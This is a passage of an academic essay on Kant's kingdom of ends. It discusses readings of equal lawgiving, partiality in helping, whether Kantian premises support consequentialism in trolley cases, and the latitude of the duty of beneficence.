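If so, the formulas do not forbid the same things, although Kant says they express the same law. In *How Are the Different Formulas of the Categorical Imperative Related?*, Geiger (2015) treats such mismatches as a reason to look for a different reading of the Formula of Universal Law. On his view, all the formulas command and prohibit the same acts, but the kingdom of ends adds a dimension to them. Kant recommended the universal-law version for judging particular cases and thought the others helped to bring the law closer to feeling. Using the kingdom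 of ends to settle cases that the universal-law test cannot therefore goes beyond the role Kant gave it.

### A legislature, a community or a metaphysical idea

Many Kantians since John Rawls have pictured the kingdom as an ideal legislature. Hill's *The kingdom of ends* (1972) presents it as a guide for moral living that improves on the Formula of Universal Law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, we should act only on principles that a community of fully rational agents could accept, with each member having an equal share in making them.

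Rawls gave the best-known model of such a choice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His choosers, behind a "veil of ignorance", know a good deal about history and the world but not who they will be or what they will value. Rawls used the device only for principles of social justice, and his choosers are self-interested, whereas Kant's lawmakers do not legislate for their own advantage. Pauer-Studer stays closer to Kant in *The Unity of Kant's Practical Philosophy*, holding that members must pursue their ends for reasons all rational agents can share. On her account, they first agree to live under common laws, and the formulas of universal law and humanity then specify what this involves.

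On the legislative reading, the duty of beneficence is the law about helping others that the kingdom's members would accept. They would surely accept some such law, since all human members have needs. But how much help it required, and for whom, would depend on what the members knew and how they reasoned.

Other Kantians emphasize what members of the kingdom do together. Korsgaard (1992), in *Creating the Kingdom of Ends*, argues that friendship at its best is a perfected form of the basic moral relation among human beings. Wood (1999) finds in Kant the ideal of a community in which everyone's ends "harmonize and coincide". This makes helping more central than it is in a legislature, whose members could pass a law of mutual aid without caring, as friends do, how each other's plans turn out.

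But friendship is a poor guide to dividing help among strangers, because nobody can share a life with everyone. Harmony is also limited, since two people who want the same job can share at most a commitment to fair terms of competition. Wood (2017), in *Formulas of the Moral Law*, argues that Kant derives general duties only from the Formula of Humanity. If he is right, the kingdom may describe the community people work towards when they help one another, but it does not give them an additional duty to help.

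Katrin Flikschuh, in *Kant's kingdom of ends: metaphysical, not political* (2010), objects to turning the kingdom into a democracy of citizens who make laws for one another. She thinks commentators have drawn parallels with Rawls that bring liberal values into Kant's text. In particular, they assimilate moral autonomy to the liberal idea that people are competent to judge what a good life is for them, whereas for Kant it means that a person freely subjects their power of choice to their own rational will. Thorpe, in *Kant's Moral Idealism*, takes the opposite view, that we can conceive of a kingdom of ends only as a political community under juridical laws. *All Kings in the Kingdom of Ends?* likewise rejects the idea that God alone is sovereign there, on the grounds that the point of the model is for people to share in sovereignty.

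Kant's text gives Flikschuh some support. Kant calls the kingdom "only an ideal", compares it to a realm of nature, and never describes the members as negotiating. He also reserves the title of sovereign for a being without needs, even though every member gives the law. But it may not matter much whether we imagine an assembly, because once the lawmakers have set aside everything that distinguishes them, they have nothing to bargain over and any one of them could legislate for all.

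Flikschuh's objection has more force against lawmakers who choose by asking what they would want for themselves. If we drop that procedure, everyone still has equal standing, because everyone has the same rational nature. But we can no longer work out what beneficence requires from people's preferences about being helped, so we have to go back to testing maxims.

### The racist who universalizes

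A man might believe that the well-being of one race, R, matters more than anyone else's, and follow the rule "Everyone must help only members of R". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a racist like this can satisfy a minimal requirement of universalizability. To do so consistently, he need only believe sincerely that his judgment is correct from every point of view and that everyone ought to agree with it, including the people it harms.

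Kant's own test is stricter, but it isn't clear that he fails it. If his rule were that each person should help only their own race, he might one day need help with nobody of his race nearby. But under the rule "Everyone must help only members of R", everyone would have to help him wherever he was, because he belongs to R, so he can will this law without giving up any help he might need.

We could require the racist to endorse the rule from every position he might occupy, including that of someone outside R. Very few racists would pass this test, but hardly any moral principles would pass it either, a point also made in the encyclopedia. For example, a committed swindler might well refuse to endorse the law against fraud.

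Equal lawgiving excludes the racist's rule without relying on how people would feel in one another's position. Kant requires a law that can arise from the will of every rational being. People outside R are rational beings, so they must be able to give the law as well as obey it. Lawmakers who abstract from personal differences also cannot cite race in favour of the racist's rule. A woman outside R who gave that rule as law would be willing that her own needs give nobody a reason to help her. Yet Kant thinks she, like everyone else, necessarily regards herself as an end in itself. Pauer-Studer lists discrimination alongside deception and exploitation among the maxims that the people affected have grounds to reject.

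The racist may insist that this woman would agree with him if she saw the truth about R. But by demanding her agreement, he treats her as someone who can recognize a law and bind herself by it. For Kant, that capacity is the basis of dignity, which has no equivalent and cannot be traded for anything with a price. So he cannot consistently appeal to her reason and claim that she is worth less.

The racist's position is more consistent if he denies that people outside R are rational and excludes them from the lawmaking altogether. He is then wrong about the facts, but the formula cannot correct him, because it presupposes that we know who the rational beings are. Equal lawgiving will not persuade a racist who refuses to start from equal standing, but it does prevent him from justifying his rule by consulting only his own will.

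### Three rules for helping

Suppose the members are choosing between three laws:

- Help whoever is in greatest need.
- Help your own family first, then others.
- Help only your own nation.

They do not know which family or nation they belong to, or whether they are rich, but they know that everyone starts life as a child, that some people need much more than others, and that a disaster can ruin a whole country.

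The nation rule is fairer than the racist's rule because it treats all nations alike. But it has the same problem as the maxim of helping only compatriots. In a famine, foreigners with full granaries may not send any grain to a farmer whose compatriots are all starving too. She could not give this law as someone whose ends matter, so the members must reject it.

Lawmakers who all came from one prosperous country might easily have missed the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls impartiality "closed" when it operates only within a fixed group. He makes this criticism of Rawls, whose choosers know they all belong to one society, although Rawls proposed a further agreement between representatives of different societies. Kant's kingdom is open from the start because it includes all rational beings. A milder preference for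 compatriots that left something for the farmer would be harder to rule out.

A rule of helping whoever is in greatest need would clearly appeal to lawmakers, since any of them may turn out to be that person. The farmer would be among the first to get help. But a small child would have nobody in particular to rely on, because her father would have to compare her needs with those of every other child whenever he had time or money to spare. The lawmakers also know that many of their ends involve particular people, even though they have abstracted from who those people are, so they have good reason to allow for such ends.

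The family rule makes a specific person responsible for most children, usually someone who knows them well, and gives every parent the same permission. But an orphan gets nothing from "your own family first" and depends entirely on "then others". If rich parents could keep finding luxuries their own children lacked, they would never get to the orphan. She could reject a law that allowed this as reasonably as the farmer rejected the nation rule. The lawmakers would therefore have to limit the family's prior claim so that something was left for other people.

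With such a limit, impartial lawmakers could accept the family rule. The rule secures equal standing, because the orphan can legislate it just as the father can. But it does not require the father to give everyone's interests equal weight, so he may have his daughter's toothache treated before a stranger's worse one. This is first-order partiality under a rule that is impartial at the second order.

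This does not show that the lawmakers must prefer the family rule to the need rule. The economist John Harsanyi had his choosers assume an equal chance of occupying each position in society, and used this assumption to defend a version of utilitarianism. His choosers would favour families only as far as this did the most good overall. T. M. Scanlon's contractors look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject, which leave considerable room for partiality. Kant requires lawmakers to be impartial, but he does not specify how they should weigh one member's loss against another's gain.

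Murphy, in *Nonlegislative Justification*, doubts that we should think about morality as lawmaking at all. Real legislators can estimate what a rule will do because enforcement and public acceptance ensure that most people comply. Moral lawmakers have no reason to assume any particular level of compliance. If everyone followed the family rule, orphans would get help. If most people help only their own families, it is unclear whether the few who go further should do more to compensate. Kant acknowledges that a member cannot expect everyone else to follow the law, but insists that it remains in force anyway. This implies that we should stay honest even among liars, but it doesn't settle how much we should give when others don't do their share.

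### Whether each action must abstract too

Godwin and the contemporary utilitarian Peter Singer, who both think we owe strangers as much moral attention as our own families, would draw a stricter lesson. If lawmakers may not use "she is my daughter" as a reason for choosing a law, it seems odd that they may use it as a reason for acting once the law is chosen. On this view, people should also abstract from personal differences in each action, so the father should help whoever needs it most.

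Some of Kant's words favour this view. He tells us to choose our maxims as lawgivers in the kingdom of ends would, and to do so "at all times", which includes the time a father spends with his family. Kant also says that anyone estimating a person's absolute worth must set aside that person's relations to other things, and being someone's daughter is surely such a relation.

But lawmakers can ignore a fact that their laws require people to consider. When they adopt "Repay your debts", they do not know who owes money to whom. A borrower still has to find out, and he breaks the law if he gives the money to the neediest person in town instead of his creditor. Similarly, the father can know whose child he is feeding and still ask whether everyone could give the law he is following. He does not have to think that his daughter has greater worth.

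The comparison with debt is limited, because a borrower has agreed to repay, while kinship, like race, is largely an accident of birth. "Help your own race first, then others" has the same form as the family rule, so the lawmakers need a reason beyond form if they accept one and reject the other. They might point out that small children depend on particular adults, whereas nobody depends this way on their race as a whole. They could add that racial preference would tend to mean that members of a poorer race were always helped last. These are good reasons to distinguish the two rules, but the father's permission to put his daughter first is then only as strong as her dependence on him, which makes it much stronger for her dinner than for her pony.

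## The case that Kant's premises lead to consequentialism

A bystander on a footbridge can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a stranger into its path. Most readers of Kant assume that he forbids this, because the bystander would be using the stranger as a means of stopping the trolley. But Kant's formulas give everyone equal standing without settling how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Some philosophers argue that his premises do settle this, in favour of consequentialism. Gluchman (2018) observes in *Kant and Consequentialism* that most of these philosophers are consequentialists, whereas many neo-Kantians, including Korsgaard, reject the idea. That is a reason to check the consequentialists' arguments closely, though they could still be right.

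### Whether Kant had already ruled it out

Kant says that an action done from duty gets its moral worth from its maxim and not from the result the agent expects. Cummiskey (1989), in *Consequentialism, Egoism, and the Moral Law*, replies that this claim is about motives and so does not refute consequentialism, as people often think it does. In the *Groundwork*, one man helps others because he enjoys spreading happiness, while another has no such inclination and helps because it is his duty. Only the dutiful man's action has moral worth, but both men aim to make other people better off. The example does not rule out adopting, out of duty, the purpose of doing as much good as possible.

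Cummiskey treats Kant's distinction between formal and material principles in the same way. Kant denies that a material principle could be a moral law. If "material" covered every principle with an aim, this would exclude consequentialism along with everything else, since Kant says that all maxims have an aim. If it covers only principles that people adopt because of some desire, it does not exclude a consequentialist principle adopted from duty. Cummiskey thinks Kant was really arguing against egoists who calculate their own enjoyment, and missed this possibility because he assumed that people who act from desire always seek pleasure.

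This argument is convincing but limited. Cummiskey concedes that Kant's views on lying and punishment are not consequentialist, and claims only that arguments about motives cannot support those views. Saja (2013), in *Konsekwencjalizm kantowski D. Cummiskeya i D. Parfita a autonomia podmiotu*, usefully distinguishes consequentialism about foundations from consequentialism about norms. The first is the view that only good results can justify a moral theory, which no Kantian can accept. The second is the view that people ought to promote certain values, with no constraints on how they do it. Kant's remarks about motives do not rule out starting from Kantian foundations and arriving at consequentialist norms.

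### What would happen if everyone did it

John Stuart Mill thought that Kant relied on consequences without admitting it. In a passage of *Utilitarianism* reprinted in LitCharts' *Immanuel Kant*, he complains that Kant fails "almost grotesquely" to find any contradiction in everyone's adopting outrageously immoral rules, and shows only that nobody would choose the results. A UC Davis lecture page illustrates this with the egoist's principle, which might produce a war of all against all if everyone adopted it. Such a world would be nasty but possible, so Kant's objection must be that nobody would want it. Mill concluded that Kant's principle makes sense only as a command to follow rules that would benefit rational beings collectively.

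Mill is right that the test involves consequences, but they are hypothetical. Kant's borrower asks what would happen if everyone made false promises, which won't happen whatever he does. The lie fails the test because nobody would then lend money on a promise, so his own plan wouldn't work. Universal false promising would also be bad for people generally, but Kant doesn't use that fact in his argument. Mill added the appeal to collective benefit. A consequentialist would ask what this one lie will do, and might well approve of it if the lender is rich and the borrower starving.

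Sidgwick claimed that Kant's ethics confirmed his own axioms. One of these, which he called the Kantian maxim, is that whatever is right for me must be right for anyone in similar circumstances. But an egoist can accept this maxim by holding that everyone ought to look after themselves, so it cannot by itself show that we should promote the general good. Kant and Sidgwick agree that we should further other people's happiness, but Sidgwick's principle of benevolence also requires us to give their good the same weight as our own.

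Sidgwick saw little value in the idea that persons are ends in themselves, because he thought of an end as something to bring about. According to *Ordinary Moral Knowledge and Philosophical Ethics in Sidgwick and Kant*, he regarded Kant as one of his masters but never studied Kant's ethics systematically. He was right that they agreed on equal standing, but he overstated the agreement when he extended it to his whole principle of benevolence.

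A consequentialist can also appeal to the universal-law test. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, points out that universal lying would defeat a liar's purpose, whereas someone who aims to do the most good would be more successful if everyone shared that aim. The consequentialist's maxim therefore passes the test, but so does the maxim of doing as much good as one can without sacrificing anyone, and the test gives no grounds for choosing between them.

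### Making other people's ends one's own

R. M. Hare was a utilitarian, meaning a consequentialist who judges outcomes by people's happiness or, in his version, by how far they get what they rationally want. He thought that Kant could have been a utilitarian, although he wasn't. Hare (1997), in *Could Kant Have Been a Utilitarian?*, starts from Kant's statement that the ends of a person who is an end in himself must also be my ends, as far as possible:

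1. I must treat other people's ends as my own, unless they are immoral.
2. When my own ends conflict, I give more weight to what I want more strongly.
3. I must settle conflicts among everyone's ends in the same way.
4. I must therefore give equal weight to ends that people will with equal strength, whoever has them.
5. Giving equal weight to equal ends results in utilitarianism.

Hare thinks the Formula of Universal Law also leads to consequentialism. I can will a maxim only if I am willing to live with it in every position, so the bystander must imagine being the man on the bridge and each of the five people on the track. Hare expects anyone who does this to will the maxim that is best overall for everyone affected.

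John Rawls objected that utilitarians do not take seriously the distinction between persons. Hare found this hard to understand, since utilitarians know that people are distinct, and Kant himself tells us to adopt their ends. But the objection makes sense against settling conflicts among different people's ends as if they all belonged to one person. If I give up a holiday to pay for dental treatment, I also get the benefit, whereas the stranger on the bridge loses his life and gets nothing in return. Making his ends mine gives me a reason to further them, but it doesn't follow that I may sacrifice them for someone else's.

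Hare's treatment of false promises creates another difficulty for him, because he thinks Kant's best argument against them is that the victim cannot share the liar's end. The stranger, who wants to live, cannot easily share the bystander's end either. Hare can reply that we need to further only the ends people would keep if they were making laws for everyone, and that an impartial lawmaker would want the five to live. But this replaces what the stranger actually wills with what an impartial version of him would will. Most arguments for convergence rely on this replacement at some point, and it is far from clear that Kant allows it.

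Hare admits that his interpretation does not fit two of Kant's four examples. Kant condemns killing oneself to escape pain, although a man in agony can certainly share his own end of escaping it, and he also condemns neglecting one's talents. Hare blames Kant's strict upbringing and a leftover belief that God made people for a purpose. Kant's arguments in these examples are weak. But Hare suggests that Kant objects to suicide because it treats a human being as at one's own disposal, and this is what people find troubling about the push. If Hare drops that sense of "using as a means", he removes the main Kantian objection to the push without answering it.

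He also suggests that everyone must be a consequentialist, because to act is to make some difference to the world. A lie, for example, is wrong because of the false belief that the liar intends to cause. He adds that moral principles determine which consequences are relevant. On this definition, a bystander who refuses to push a stranger to his death, whatever happens, is also a consequentialist, because the only relevant consequence under his principle is the stranger's death at his hands. Kant may well be a consequentialist in this sense, but that doesn't commit him to doing the most good.

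### Laws that everyone could choose

In "Kantianism for Consequentialists" (2002), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that someone can accept Kant's foundations and still reject deontological constraints. Suppose a rational agent is choosing between a law that allows pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people on the track and a law that forbids it. If he has an equal chance of being any of the six, he is five times as likely to be on the track as on the bridge, so the law that allows the push gives him the better chance of surviving.

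This resembles Harsanyi's reasoning, and one can object that Kant asks whether I can will a law without contradiction, not whether the law gives me good odds. Herman's point that a rational agent does not gamble with the ability to act is less useful here, because the agent risks death under either law. If the choice is between two lotteries, the agent should choose the law that allows the push, so a Kantian has to deny that choosing a moral law is like choosing a lottery.

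Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) contains a more careful argument. Parfit revises Kant's universal-law formula into what he calls the Kantian Contractualist Formula, on which everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. As Saja reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
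2. People can rationally will whatever they have sufficient reason to will.
3. There are some optimific principles, meaning principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.
4. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to will these principles, because things go best when they go as everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial standpoint.
5. Nobody has conflicting reasons that decisively outweigh the impartial ones.
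6. Everyone could therefore rationally will the optimific principles.
7. Nobody can find significantly worse principles that everyone could also rationally will.
8. Everyone ought therefore to follow the optimific principles.

Saja thinks the hardest claim to defend is that nothing outweighs the impartial reasons. The stranger has an excellent reason to prefer a law that keeps him alive. Parfit says that the stranger would also have sufficient reason to accept a law under which he dies and the five live, but does not call the preference for survival irrational. The stranger cannot object that the push would be wrong, because the argument is supposed to determine what is wrong and would be circular if it assumed the answer.

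Susan Wolf objects at a later step. She thinks that people who value their autonomy could rationally will somewhat worse principles that protect them from being sacrificed. Parfit answers that people's actual consent cannot always be decisive, or we could never punish anyone, and that what matters is whether they could rationally consent. Wolf's objection then depends on whether the five, who would die under her protective principles, could rationally will them too. Parfit can say that both self-interest and the impartial good count against doing so. Wolf needs the five to care enough about not living at other people's disposal, as some people do.

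Even if Parfit's argument works, it supports following rules rather than maximizing the good in each action. He agreed with Sidgwick that things would go worse if everyone always tried to do the most good. The optimific principles would forbid stealing, lying and breaking promises even in some cases where these acts would have better results, and they would let people give priority to themselves and those close to them. As in Hooker's rule consequentialism, impartiality is second-order, meaning that it applies to the choice of principles rather than to each decision.

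So the bystander cannot conclude that he ought to push just because five is more than one. He would have to know whether things would go best if everyone accepted a rule that allowed pushing. Parfit thinks that if so, our impartial reasons to want that rule would outweigh any personal reluctance to kill. But a rule that allowed people to sacrifice any passer-by who might be useful would cause a lot of fear and might not save many lives.

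### Cummiskey's argument from equal worth

David Cummiskey argues from the Formula of Humanity. Cummiskey (1996), in *Kantian Consequentialism*, accepts that rational nature has a value prior to pleasure and every other good, but denies that Kant's ethics justifies any constraint on maximizing the good. He maintains that Kant's normative theory, consistently followed, *is* a form of consequentialism, which is a bolder claim than Hare's. Drawing on Saja's summary, one can set out his argument in six steps:

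1. Rational nature is an end in itself and has unconditional worth.
2. All rational beings have this worth equally.
3. The rational response to such worth is to promote it, by securing the conditions people need in order to be rational agents.
4. Since everyone's worth counts equally, it is better to secure these conditions for more people than for fewer.
5. Kant's premises give no reason against sacrificing some people when that is the only way to do so.
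6. One must therefore sometimes sacrifice some to save more.

Cummiskey's theory differs from utilitarianism because it has two tiers of value, with what people need for rational agency ranked above their happiness. So the bystander may not push the stranger to entertain a stadium crowd, however large. *Dignity, Contractualism and Consequentialism* (Cummiskey 2008) develops this account of dignity, and Saja reports that it includes a right not to be a tool for other people's non-moral purposes. It does not include a right against being sacrificed when this would prevent more extensive violations of people's rights.

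The obvious objection is that pushing the stranger treats him merely as a means. Cummiskey answers that the bystander would be following a principle that the stranger, as a rational being, must also accept. He adds that if sacrificing someone's interests for moral reasons always treated that person merely as a means, there could be no positive duties.

Kantians often reply that the stranger has not consented. But Kant accepts self-defence and punishment, even though the person harmed rarely consents. Cummiskey also imagines a car accident that leaves the driver unhurt but two passengers badly injured. Nobody can telephone, and the owner of the only house nearby refuses to take the passengers to hospital. Cummiskey thinks the driver is permitted to steal the owner's car. If so, people can sometimes fulfil their duty of beneficence only by overriding someone's rights, and Kantians cannot assume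 that perfect duties always take priority over imperfect ones.

The example is good, but the stranger's position differs from the car owner's. The car owner is refusing to do what he ought to do, and will probably get his car back. The stranger is refusing to do what he ought to do only if he has a duty to throw himself onto the track. Kant did not ask people to give up their true needs for the happiness of others, and life is presumably one of those needs. Cummiskey could reply that the lives of five people matter more than anyone's happiness, but to show that the stranger must therefore die for them, he needs his earlier premise that the worth of persons is something to promote.

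### Respect, promotion and price

Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible, whereas respecting it means acting within the limits it sets. Someone who promotes honesty will tell one lie to prevent two other lies, but someone who respects honesty will not. Deontologists often assume that persons call for respect in this sense. Cummiskey rightly objects that they cannot prove this from the meaning of the word "respect". Consequentialists have their own idea of respect, which *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton 1984) describes as recognizing that everyone's good has an equal claim on us. Railton says that whenever deontologists are appalled by manipulation that consequentialism would justify, consequentialists can point to a failure to help that deontology would justify.

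Bader argues that whether we should respect or promote something depends on what kind of thing it is. We can respect a person, who already exists, but we can promote only a state of affairs that might come about. If humanity were a value to promote, one person's dignity would be commensurable with another's, and five people's humanity would outweigh one person's. Bader quotes Robert Nozick's remark that Kant would then have told us to "minimize the use of humanity simply as a means". Bader also points out that for Kant the only unconditionally good thing is a good will, which many rational beings lack, so humanity cannot have the unconditional value that Cummiskey's argument begins with. This objection also counts against Kantians who derive beneficence from the value of humanity.

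Dean (2000), in *Cummiskey's Kantian Consequentialism*, objects that Cummiskey first identifies what has value and then infers what rational agents should do about it. Dean says that for Kant, having value just is being the object of rational choice. We therefore have to know how a rational agent would treat persons before we can say what their worth requires, so Cummiskey cannot infer from their worth alone that we should promote it.

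Dean also mentions a doubt about whether the theory is consequentialist at all, since it maximizes the conditions for rational agency instead of rational agency itself, and requires those conditions to be equal. His main reply blocks Cummiskey's inference but does not establish a constraint, because rational agents might still choose to push.

Kant's account of dignity in the *Groundwork* (4:434–435) might support a constraint. He says that something has a price if we can replace it with an equivalent, and dignity if it has no equivalent. Skill and diligence have a market price, while morality has dignity, as does humanity insofar as it is capable of morality. Cummiskey can accept this account. On his view, dignity means we may not trade a person for any quantity of things that have a price, but because rational beings have equal dignity, we may still prefer to save more of them.

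Thomas Hill's stricter reading is that nobody may exchange what has dignity for anything, including the dignity of ten or a thousand other people. This seems closer to Kant's words, because if a person has no equivalent, saving five others doesn't make up for the loss of one. But Kant is contrasting persons with things, and doesn't discuss a choice between one person and several.

Weinstock (2000), in *David Cummiskey, Kantian Consequentialism*, argues that on Cummiskey's reading of the passage, sacrificing one person to save two makes sense only if it doesn't matter which individuals exist as long as there are as many as possible. It should then be just as good to kill someone so that two new people come into existence. Cummiskey avoids this by considering only effects on people who already exist, but Weinstock finds the restriction ad hoc. He may be too hard on Cummiskey, since we can owe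 something to people who exist without owing existence to anyone. But it is fair to ask why a theory that starts from the irreplaceable worth of each person should let saving a larger number make up for the loss of one.

### Mattering without mattering an amount

Noggle (2003), in *Resisting the Seductive Appeal of Consequentialism*, thinks the mistake comes earlier, when we ask how much each person matters. The only decent answer is "equally", and it then seems that equal needs must matter equally and that we should do whatever satisfies the most need overall.

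Noggle explains the step with algebra. Suppose a need of intensity *I* gives other people a reason of strength *F*(*I*) to meet it. If mattering comes in amounts, someone who mattered twice as much would give others reasons twice as strong, and people who matter equally have the same *F*. Equally intense needs then give equally strong reasons, and all these reasons lie on one scale. Adding them up takes a further assumption, though it seems natural, because one can compare needs two at a time without believing that many small ones outweigh a large one.

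Noggle compares mattering to being square. Two lakes are equally warm if they have the same amount of warmth, but two signs are equally square just because each of them is square. People may matter equally in the way the signs are equally square, just because each of them matters. He thinks Kant had something like this in mind when he contrasted dignity with price.

Noggle argues that we should add each person who matters in this way to our ultimate ends, the things we care about for their own sake. Someone with several ultimate ends can choose which to promote today, but will not deliberately set one back to promote another, since that would treat it as a mere means. So the bystander may fail to save the five and still have them as ends, but if he pushed the stranger, he would show that the stranger is not one of his ultimate ends.

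Not all ultimate ends seem to work like this. A botanist who cares about six rare trees, each for its own sake, would probably cut one down to stop a fire from reaching the other five. Noggle makes an exception for tragic choices, such as the one in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a guard forces Sophie to choose between her two children. But Sophie would otherwise lose both children, while the stranger is in no danger until the bystander pushes him. Noggle does show that persons can matter equally without there being any total to maximize. But the ban on pushing doesn't seem to follow from the concept of an ultimate end, since the botanist has such ends and would probably sacrifice one to save the others.

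### Why not minimize the violations?

Cummiskey asks how concern for the value of rational beings could lead anyone to refuse to sacrifice some of them to prevent greater losses. The question seems unanswerable partly because it omits the distinction between losses and violations. In the footbridge case, the five people are about to die in an accident, and nobody is mistreating them. Pushing the stranger would raise the number of people used merely as a means from zero to one, so someone who only wanted to minimize such use would not push him.

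To compare one violation with five, suppose five murderers are each about to push someone off a bridge, and the bystander can stop them only by pushing the stranger. If he refuses because using a person in this way is so terrible, he allows five people to suffer the same thing.

Korsgaard answers that this seems paradoxical only if we think of an action as a way of producing results. As Cummiskey explains her view, an action is an act done for a purpose, and it is justified when the act and the purpose together make a good reason. If pushing a man to prevent other murders could never be a good reason, it is wrong however many murders it would prevent. Cummiskey accepts this conception of action for the sake of argument and asks why doing the most good could not provide such reasons. He is right that she has not ruled this out. But he can no longer treat consequentialism as the default and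 leave deontologists to justify every constraint, and Saja thinks his earlier argument depends on doing so.

Kamm (1992), in *Non-consequentialism, the person as an end-in-itself, and the significance of status*, connects restrictions on harming people with the idea that a person is an end in itself. Kamm thinks being inviolable is a status that people keep even when someone violates it. If morality allowed a bystander to push one person to prevent five murders, everyone, including the five he saves, would be the kind of being that others may sacrifice. By refusing, he allows more murders but does not imply that anyone may be used this way.

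Kagan replied that a morality which allowed the push would make everyone more "saveable", and that this is a status too. If we are choosing the status we would most like to have, it is hard to say why we should choose inviolability. A Kantian can answer that we are not choosing, because being an end in oneself already means not being at other people's disposal. That is a natural reading of Kant, but it relies on the Formula of Humanity to support the constraint, so Kamm's point about status adds little.

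### What the bystander would have to believe

Cummiskey and his critics agree that all six people are ends in themselves and that none is worth more than another. They also agree that the bystander ought to help the five by shouting a warning if he can. They disagree about whether the rational response to a person's worth is to promote it. If Cummiskey is right that it is, the bystander has more worth to protect on the track than on the bridge, and he should push the stranger. If worth is instead a standing that each person has, pushing the stranger cannot increase it, and the duty to help the five covers only ways of helping that also respect the stranger.

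The critics can accept that it is sometimes permissible to cause one death to prevent five. Against Professional Philosophy's *A Theory of Human Dignity* (2021) contrasts a surgeon who kills a healthy patient for his organs with a trolley driver who steers away from five people and hits one. Almost everyone condemns the surgeon, but many people would permit the driver's choice. The driver's plan would work just as well if the other track were empty, while the surgeon needs his patient, as the bystander needs the stranger's body. Cummiskey could point out that being used makes death no worse for the victim. But Kant evaluates maxims, and the bystander's maxim includes using the stranger as a means.

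The case changes again if the stranger decides to jump. Dean leaves open the possibility that a person may sacrifice himself, though Kant's own view is less clear because he was strict about suicide. The critics can therefore admire the stranger for jumping and still condemn the bystander for pushing him. Cummiskey thinks that if the stranger has a duty to give up his life for the five, the bystander may enforce that duty.

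## How much one must help, and whether one may favour one's own

A man has £1,000 a month left after paying for food, rent and the other costs of a modest life. His mother has had a stroke and cannot safely wash or cook without a carer, who costs £400 a month. Taxis to her bridge club would cost another £200. A relief agency could use his money to keep people alive in a famine in a distant country. He would also like to take cello lessons and go on holiday. Kant's arguments give him a duty to help others, with nobody excluded, but he cannot tell from them how much of the £1,000 to give or whether his mother may come first.

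Kant himself holds that the duty to help has an impartial ground but allows partiality in how one fulfils it. The mother and the famine victims have a claim on the man for the same reason, that they are ends in themselves, but he may do much more for her than for them. Some critics think this lets people off too lightly while other people starve. Others think that a man who needs an impartial ground for helping his mother does not love her properly.

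### Equal wishes and unequal help

Kant explains the combination when he discusses the command to love your neighbour as yourself (6:451–452). He observes that some people are closer to me than others, and that I am closest to myself. If I owe more to those who are closer, I seem to contradict myself when I say that I ought to love everyone as I love myself. Kant resolves this by separating wishing from acting. I can wish everyone equally well, but when I act I may "vary the degree greatly in accordance with the different objects of my love" (in the translation that Baron and Fahmy use), and my maxim will still be universal.

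A universal maxim can have such unequal results because a maxim is universal if everyone can act on it and nobody falls outside its scope, however unequal the gifts. A policy of helping people in need, and helping those close to one most, permits every son to favour those close to him. It also gives the man a reason to send something to the famine. Baron and Fahmy have occasionally met the belief that Kant wanted people to choose impartially among the possible recipients, but they see no evidence for it.

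The passage says only that people *may* favour those close to them. *The ethics of partiality* (Lange, 2022) distinguishes such permissions from associative duties, which require people to give priority to family, friends or other intimates. Someone who neglects an associative duty wrongs the person it is owed to, and he may have to make large sacrifices to fulfil it. For example, a father might have to risk his life to save his drowning child, but not to save a stranger. Kant accepted both permissions and duties of this kind, since he thought that children, parents, spouses, friends and past benefactors can all have special claims. If nobody else will pay for the carer, the man probably must. He is permitted to pay for the taxis, but it would be hard to argue that he wrongs his mother if he doesn't.

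Baron and Fahmy add that some of the reasons for concentrating on people nearby have weakened since Kant's time, because it is now easy to help someone thousands of miles away. They also think it would be wrong to help close friends and altogether neglect everyone else. So the man cannot fulfil the whole duty by caring for his mother, however much he does for her.

### Latitude and true needs

Kant argues that ethics allows latitude in how we help others because it commands maxims rather than actions. If the law requires a person only to make the happiness of others his end, it cannot specify exactly how he should serve that end or how much he should do for it (6:390). He can give to famine relief or to a hospice, and he can give more or less.

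Kant then qualifies this. He says that a wide duty does not permit people to make exceptions to the maxim, but only to limit one maxim of duty by another, as when love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbour in general. This example is a very close precedent for the man's hiring the carer. It does not clearly cover the cello, because a wish to play it is not, on the face of it, a maxim of duty.

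Immediately afterwards, Kant describes merit and demerit in a way that sounds much more lenient. Fulfilling an imperfect duty is merit (+*a*). Failing to fulfil it is normally just an absence of merit (0), and becomes demerit (−*a*) only if the agent has made it a principle not to comply. So if the man sends nothing to the famine in March, he has missed a chance of merit, but if he has resolved never to send anything, he has a vice. This is hard to reconcile with a ban on exceptions, and most of the disagreement about Kant's view comes from interpreters emphasising one remark or the other.

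Kant also limits how much people must sacrifice. They may keep what meets their "true needs", and he leaves them to judge what those are (6:393). If he meant things like food and shelter, this limit would not let the man keep any of the thousand pounds, because he has already paid for those. But Kant says that true needs depend on a person's "sensibilities" and mentions them alongside happiness, which suggests that he meant something broader. For example, a lonely man who lives for music might truly need his cello.

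Vogt, in *Duties to Others*, regrets that Kant did not spell out the idea of true needs, since it could allow what matters to people, and not only their other duties, to limit how much they must do for others. She finds the idea again in his discussion of avarice, where he condemns misers who leave their own true needs unmet, but he doesn't explain it there either. Vogt suggests that he may have left the judgement to each person out of respect, because he thought it worse to intrude on someone's decision about what he cannot do without than to let him get it wrong. That is an attractive thought, although people with money very readily come to see more things as needs.

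### Lenient and strict readings

Thomas Hill gives the best-known lenient reading of the duty. On his reading, the duty is to help sometimes and to some extent, so a person may turn down a particular request simply because he would rather do something else, provided he is ready to help on other occasions. Hill later clarified that he meant only the general duty of beneficence, and that the categorical imperative might still demand help in some situations.

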